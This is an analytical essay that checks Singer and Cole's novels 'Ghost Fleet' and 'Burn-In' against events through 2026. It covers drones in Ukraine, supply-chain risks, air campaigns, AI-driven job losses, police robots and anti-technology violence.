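All this assumes that the United States needs what Ukraine has. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, disputes that in "America's Drone Delusion," published in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2025. Small drones dominate in Ukraine, he argues, because neither side controls the air and two land armies face each other along a thinly held front. A war with China would be fought mainly at sea and in the air, across thousands of miles. The longest-range fiber-optic drones in common use fly about 15 miles, and no small drone can catch a jet at high altitude. Drones with enough range and performance would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, or as much as $30 million for a stealthy one that accompanies fighters. Bronk adds that China, which has the world's largest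 drone industry, is itself prioritizing crewed aircraft, warships and missiles.

CNAS agrees about the distances but worries more about the drones, because it thinks China's large fleet could give China an edge in a war over Taiwan. Bronk concedes that Taiwan could use hundreds of thousands of small drones to defend its beaches. His argument is a good reason not to judge the Pentagon by drone counts alone. It barely weakens Singer's forecast, because Bronk thinks the United States is also losing its lead in crewed aircraft and ships.

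### The novel's record

*Ghost Fleet* depicts the war Bronk has in mind. Singer and Cole deserve credit for several of the successes they claimed for the book in 2025.

The novel's warning about compromised supply chains was right. In September 2022 the Pentagon paused F-35 deliveries after finding a Chinese alloy in one of the plane's magnets. Nobody had sabotaged the magnet, but two years later Israel blew up thousands of sabotaged pagers that it had sold to Hezbollah through front companies. Steckler reports that many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers.

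The authors were also right that cheap weapons would threaten expensive ones, though so far the best evidence comes from Russian losses. Ukraine, which had almost no navy, sank the cruiser Moskva in April 2022, and in June 2025 it hit strategic bombers at their bases with small drones smuggled in on trucks. The authors were partly right about the cyberattack that opens the novel's war. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before the 2022 invasion, but Ukraine's forces kept communicating, while the Americans in the novel go blind. The authors were also partly right about autonomous drones, for the reasons already given about Ukraine.

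China and Russia have grown closer, as "Ghost Fleet" forecast. They declared a "no limits" partnership in February 2022, and Chinese parts keep Russian drone factories running. But their navies had already been exercising together since 2012, three years before the novel came out. The two countries also fight as allies in the novel, while China has not joined Russia's war in Ukraine.

"Ghost Fleet" was wrong about the American fleet getting a railgun, which fires shells with electromagnetic force instead of gunpowder. In the novel, it is the decisive weapon of the destroyer Zumwalt. The US Navy had a working prototype on land in 2015 but stopped developing it in 2021, and it is now fitting the real Zumwalt with hypersonic missiles. Japan has since test-fired a railgun at sea, and American plans for a new battleship, announced in December 2025, include one. But Singer promised on his website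 technologies that were real "or could be soon", and the American fleet still has no railgun after 11 years.

The space-minded billionaire in "Ghost Fleet" cannot be scored, because he is a character in a plot and Singer and Cole presented him as a prediction only after events had come to resemble the novel. He goes to war in orbit, which does resemble Elon Musk's role in Ukraine. Musk's Starlink satellites have carried much of Ukraine's military communications since 2022, and he has personally refused to extend coverage for an attack.

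If the billionaire counted in Singer and Cole's favor, the parts of the plot that the review leaves out would have to count too, and two of those would count against them. In the novel, a junta of officers and tycoons has replaced the Communist Party, but the real party has tightened its hold on both groups. It halted the stock market debut of Jack Ma's company Ant in 2020 and has since purged some of its most senior generals. China also occupies Hawaii in the novel, some 5,000 miles from its coast, whereas Bronk expects any ground fighting to be over islands much nearer to China, such as Taiwan.

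A warning may fail to come true because its readers acted on it. The investigations that Singer and Cole credit to the novel don't settle whether this happened. A Senate committee had already reported in 2012 that more than a million suspected counterfeit parts had entered the military supply chain, so officials didn't need the novel to learn about bad microchips. To credit the novel with averting a danger, a scorer would need to know what officials were already planning and what they changed after reading it. Without that evidence, a danger that has gone away can't be scored, because otherwise every warning would count as a success whether or not it came true. The supply-chain warning can be scored without such evidence because the Chinese parts are still in the supply chain.

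### Easier wars

Singer's most political claim in 2009 was that robots might make war easier to start. He took it partly from Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan, who supported uncrewed systems because they save lives but feared that leaders and voters would come to think war required no sacrifice. Korb predicted "more Kosovos and less Iraqs", meaning more punitive bombing, like NATO's 1999 campaign against Serbia, and fewer invasions.

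Singer hedged, writing that Korb might be wrong and that the lure of an easy first strike might lead to more wars like Iraq. He thought robots "may" draw the country into more wars, and *War of the Machines* (Singer 2010) still treated this as an open question.

Korb's forecast, which Singer relayed, was right about the pattern. Since 2009 the United States has bombed Libya, Yemen, Somalia, Syria and Iran, among other countries, but has launched no invasion like that of Iraq. The 2026 war on Iran fits too. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in its first 38 days, and Steckler finds that they struggled to get favorable results from the bombardment. Singer had similarly warned that strikes from afar would yield "incomplete victories at best". There are exceptions, such as the January 2026 raid in which American troops on the ground captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

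It is much harder to show that robots caused any of this. Kosovo came before armed drones, as did the 1998 cruise missile strikes on Sudan and Afghanistan that Singer cited. Crewed aircraft did most of the bombing in Libya. Voters and presidents who remembered Iraq had reason enough to avoid another invasion, with or without robots. Drone strikes in Pakistan rose to about 120 in 2010 and had stopped by 2019, although the drones kept improving.

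AI had a clearer effect on how the Iran war was fought. According to Steckler, an official told a reporter that software had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. War on the Rocks also gives a figure of 5,000 in a single day. Faster targeting explains the pace of the war, but not much about why a president started it.

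Testing Singer's claim requires evidence from the decision to use force, and two cases come close to providing it. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could continue operations in Libya without approval, partly because no American ground troops were involved and the risk of casualties was low. This is very close to the mechanism Korb feared, though it concerned continuing a war and applied to crewed jets as well as drones. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. In that case, using an uncrewed aircraft made war less likely. Korb's pattern has held, but Singer's claim about its cause cannot be scored.

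## "Burn-In" scored against work and robots in 2026

*Burn-In* came out in May 2020, when the pandemic had shut down much of the American economy. Singer and Cole never say what year the story is set in, and Singer gave two reasons in Task & Purpose's *Futurist P.W. Singer on military computing, the mind-blowing rise of AI*. The first was that a recession, a war or a pandemic can speed a technology up or slow it down. The second was that a date can embarrass an author, as 2001 did Arthur C. Clarke. "You put a date on it, and sometimes it doesn't age well," Singer said.

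Singer and Cole left hints about when the story is set. Keegan remembers her parents playing Nine Inch Nails, which Singer said puts the story more than a year away but not several generations. Cole told the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, that it happens "a decade or two from now", so between 2030 and 2040. In *The Ayabmuk World*, a review for Lawfare, Rosenzweig (2020) took the story to be set five to 20 years ahead and thought Singer and Cole predicted faster change than he would.

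The three main forecasts in "Burn-In" therefore can't be wrong yet. The novel predicts that AI and robots will put people out of work on a large scale, including professionals, that a general-purpose robot will work as a police officer's partner, and that some of the people harmed by automation will turn to violence. A scorer can still check whether events are heading that way.

### Lawyers, coders and call centers

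Singer himself predicted "massive job displacement" in a May 2020 talk, according to ASU News' *AI may present a different kind of revolution*. He cited estimates from several studies that automation would replace between 9% and 47% of current occupations within two decades, and said that even 9% would be "a really big deal".

The 47% comes from a 2013 Oxford study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who rated 702 occupations by how easily machines could take them over. They estimated what technology could do, not how many people employers would dismiss. They also suggested a horizon of a decade or two, which Singer counted from 2020 instead of 2013, adding seven years. The 9% probably comes from a 2016 OECD study that looked at the tasks within each job and found that most jobs include some that are hard to automate.

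In *Protests of the Future Will Have More Anger, More AI, More Helplessness*, an essay written that June for The Daily Beast, Singer and Cole allowed that the true figure might be half the larger estimate of 47%, and that everyone displaced might find new work. If so, the forecast could come true while total employment kept rising.

Singer and Cole made a riskier forecast about professionals, since the Oxford study had put the risk for lawyers at only about 4%. Keegan's husband is a lawyer who has lost his career to software, and the lawyers who still have work fight over billable seconds. Cole said the character came from studies of white-collar work, and that people wrongly think of automation as something that "happens to other people".

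AI has taken over tasks. Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Its engineers still have jobs, but they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

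Only 2% of firms using AI in late 2025 and early 2026 reported cutting jobs because of it, and two-thirds used it mainly to help with tasks. These figures come from a Census Bureau paper summarized in *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion.

The layoff figures are small too, and the headline of Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* is a fair summary of the year. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that companies have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts since May 2023, about 1,200 of them in October 2026. American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count also depends on companies' own explanations, and a chief executive may prefer to blame AI than admit that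 the company hired too many people in 2021.

The effect is easier to see in hiring. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would have produced, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely moved in the economy as a whole. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

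Call centers offer a cleaner test, because chatbots do much the same work. Their worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centers grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while the other work kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs can't explain the change. Only about one in nine workers who move on reaches a better-paid field such as software or technical support.

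Even for call centers, the evidence is mixed. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which runs many of the world's call centers, added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.9 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes people who do other kinds of office work. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, so some of the jobs may have moved to Manila before they could be automated.

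Total employment has not fallen. The rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar work lost 700,000. Singer and Cole look right about the direction for office workers, but their estimate of the scale looks much too high so far. Even if AI caused the whole white-collar shortfall, that would be about 1% of American workers, while Singer's lowest figure was 9%.

The forecast of mass displacement is not yet due. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs now expects something close to Singer's low figure, and that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs found companies tend to save automation layoffs for downturns. If he is right, the next recession will be a better test of the forecast than any figure from 2026. Singer has already done better than Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, whom he mocked for saying the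 problem was 50 to 100 years away.

Cole did worse on the pandemic. He said Americans could not count on their old jobs being there afterwards. By mid-2022 unemployment was back at its pre-pandemic level of 3.5%, though not everyone had returned to the same job.

### A robot on patrol

Keegan's partner is TAMS, a five-foot humanoid robot with a face modeled on a Japanese Noh mask. In The Daily Beast's *A Fact-Based Fantasy With Drones, Robots, and Rioting on the Washington Mall*, an excerpt from the novel, TAMS counts a crowd of 368,242 and tells her from ten meters away that a senator is lying. In another excerpt, Singer and Cole's *An A.I. Revolution Transforms America*, it locks its fingers around a robber's wrists and reads him his rights. It keeps summarizing Supreme Court case law while someone shoots at Keegan, because that was the last order she gave it.

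Singer described TAMS to Task & Purpose as the software of Siri or Alexa "moved slightly forward", in a body descended from military robots and the Boston Dynamics machine that does parkour. Such software has already advanced much further than that. A 2026 language model would handle the case law better than TAMS does and would probably detect the gunfire.

The robot's physical abilities are harder to achieve. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A failure rate of one in 25 may be tolerable when the robot is handling car parts, but it would not be in an arrest, which is also a harder task because the suspect may try to escape.

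TAMS can also switch between jobs, so Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the closer comparison. The firm tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a model that wasn't built to control a robot, but a robot that fails about four in ten attempts in simulation is not ready to work as a partner on the street.

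American police still mostly use robots the way their bomb squads have for decades, with an officer at the controls. In 2024 a man in Massachusetts shot a robot dog that the state police had sent into a house ahead of them. The robot took the gunfire instead of the officers, but it didn't have to make any decisions. New York tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023. It couldn't climb stairs, police officers had to accompany it, and the city withdrew it after a few months. A humanoid that joined police on the streets of Shenzhen in 2025 looked more like TAMS, but it mainly waved and shook hands with passersby.

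The novel's forecast of a robot partner is not yet due either, and it is further from coming true than the forecast of the displaced lawyer. In his 2020 talk Singer described hardware and software as "crashing together", but the novel gives most of its attention to the hardware. Dennis, reviewing *Burn-In* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, criticized it for being "mostly confined to the physical world". The job figures support his criticism. Wilkins lists marketing, graphic design, customer service and tech among the fields that AI has hit, and people in all of them work at screens. An out-of-work lawyer stands near an out-of-work day laborer in the novel's angry crowd. In 2026 the laborer has better prospects, partly because of AI. Goldman counts 319,000 new construction jobs in building data centers.

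A reader who used *Burn-In* to prepare for the 2020s would have watched for robots on the sidewalk and paid too little attention to AI that writes code. Robots may still catch up, since the software that is improving so quickly also controls them.

Cole saw this more clearly in his interview with the Modern War Institute than the novel suggests. He said that front-line robots got most of the attention, but that the military would find it easier to introduce the technology in logistics, personnel management and intelligence analysis over the next five or ten years. He was right about intelligence work, where software sped up American targeting in the 2026 war on Iran, though the credit for that forecast is his and not Singer's.

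### The new Luddites

Singer had been thinking about violence against technology since *Wired for War*. In *Prepare for the Robot Wars* (Singer 2009), he reported that Richard Clarke, the official who had warned before September 11 of a major al-Qaeda attack, expected a rise of "neo Ludditism", or violent opposition to new technology. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Singer added that future terrorism "may therefore be a mix" of an updated al-Qaeda and the Unabomber, the American mathematician whose mail bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995.

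The prediction was Clarke's, and Singer's own addition cannot be scored because it says only what "may" happen. Two weeks later, at the Carnegie Council, Singer pointed out that people already bombed abortion clinics and shot doctors, and suggested that robots might provoke the same kind of violence.

The motive in that comparison is moral, but by 2020 Singer and Cole had made it largely economic. Singer told the Baltimore Post-Examiner that rapid change would make some people "lash out" and that some would "fight change itself". In their essay, he and Cole recalled that the Luddites were craftsmen whom the first factories had put out of work. They told Americans to prepare for a turbulent decade, so this forecast runs to about 2030.

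The novel's terrorist recreates the biblical plagues by hacking Washington's infrastructure. Sullivan (2020), in *SWJ Book Review*, describes the movement behind the attacks as a mixture of neo-Nazis, neo-Marxists and environmental activists. These plot elements are not scored here as forecasts. Singer nevertheless said within weeks of publication that the novel's riot at the Lincoln Memorial and its fence around the White House had come true. But the crowds of June 2020 were protesting against police violence after the killing of George Floyd, not against automation.

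Real attacks on technology have been few, and their motives fit Clarke's version better than the novel's. In 2011 a Mexican group that admired the Unabomber and feared nanotechnology injured two professors with a parcel bomb. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and prosecutors cited writings about AI driving humanity to extinction. Neither attack was about a lost job. Crowds also burned Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco in 2024 and in Los Angeles in 2025. However, the Los Angeles fires came during protests against immigration raids, and nobody established a clear motive for the San Francisco fire.

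Clarke's forecast, which Singer relayed, is partly right, since people have used violence to stop new technology but nothing like a wave of terrorism has followed. The 2020 forecast that economic harm would drive the violence is not yet due, and little evidence supports it so far. One reason may be that AI has mostly reduced hiring rather than caused layoffs. Unlike a worker who is laid off, a graduate who gets no reply to an application doesn't know whom to blame, because they can't tell whether software was the cause.

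Opponents of AI have instead turned to voting. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained mostly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

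Singer and Cole wrote that the next anger "might" produce "entirely new political movements". These votes could count as support for that forecast, since AI's demand for power can contribute to higher electricity bills, which are an economic harm. But the crowd on the Mall in the novel is angry about a different harm and wants its work back, while many of the real voters were turning away construction jobs.
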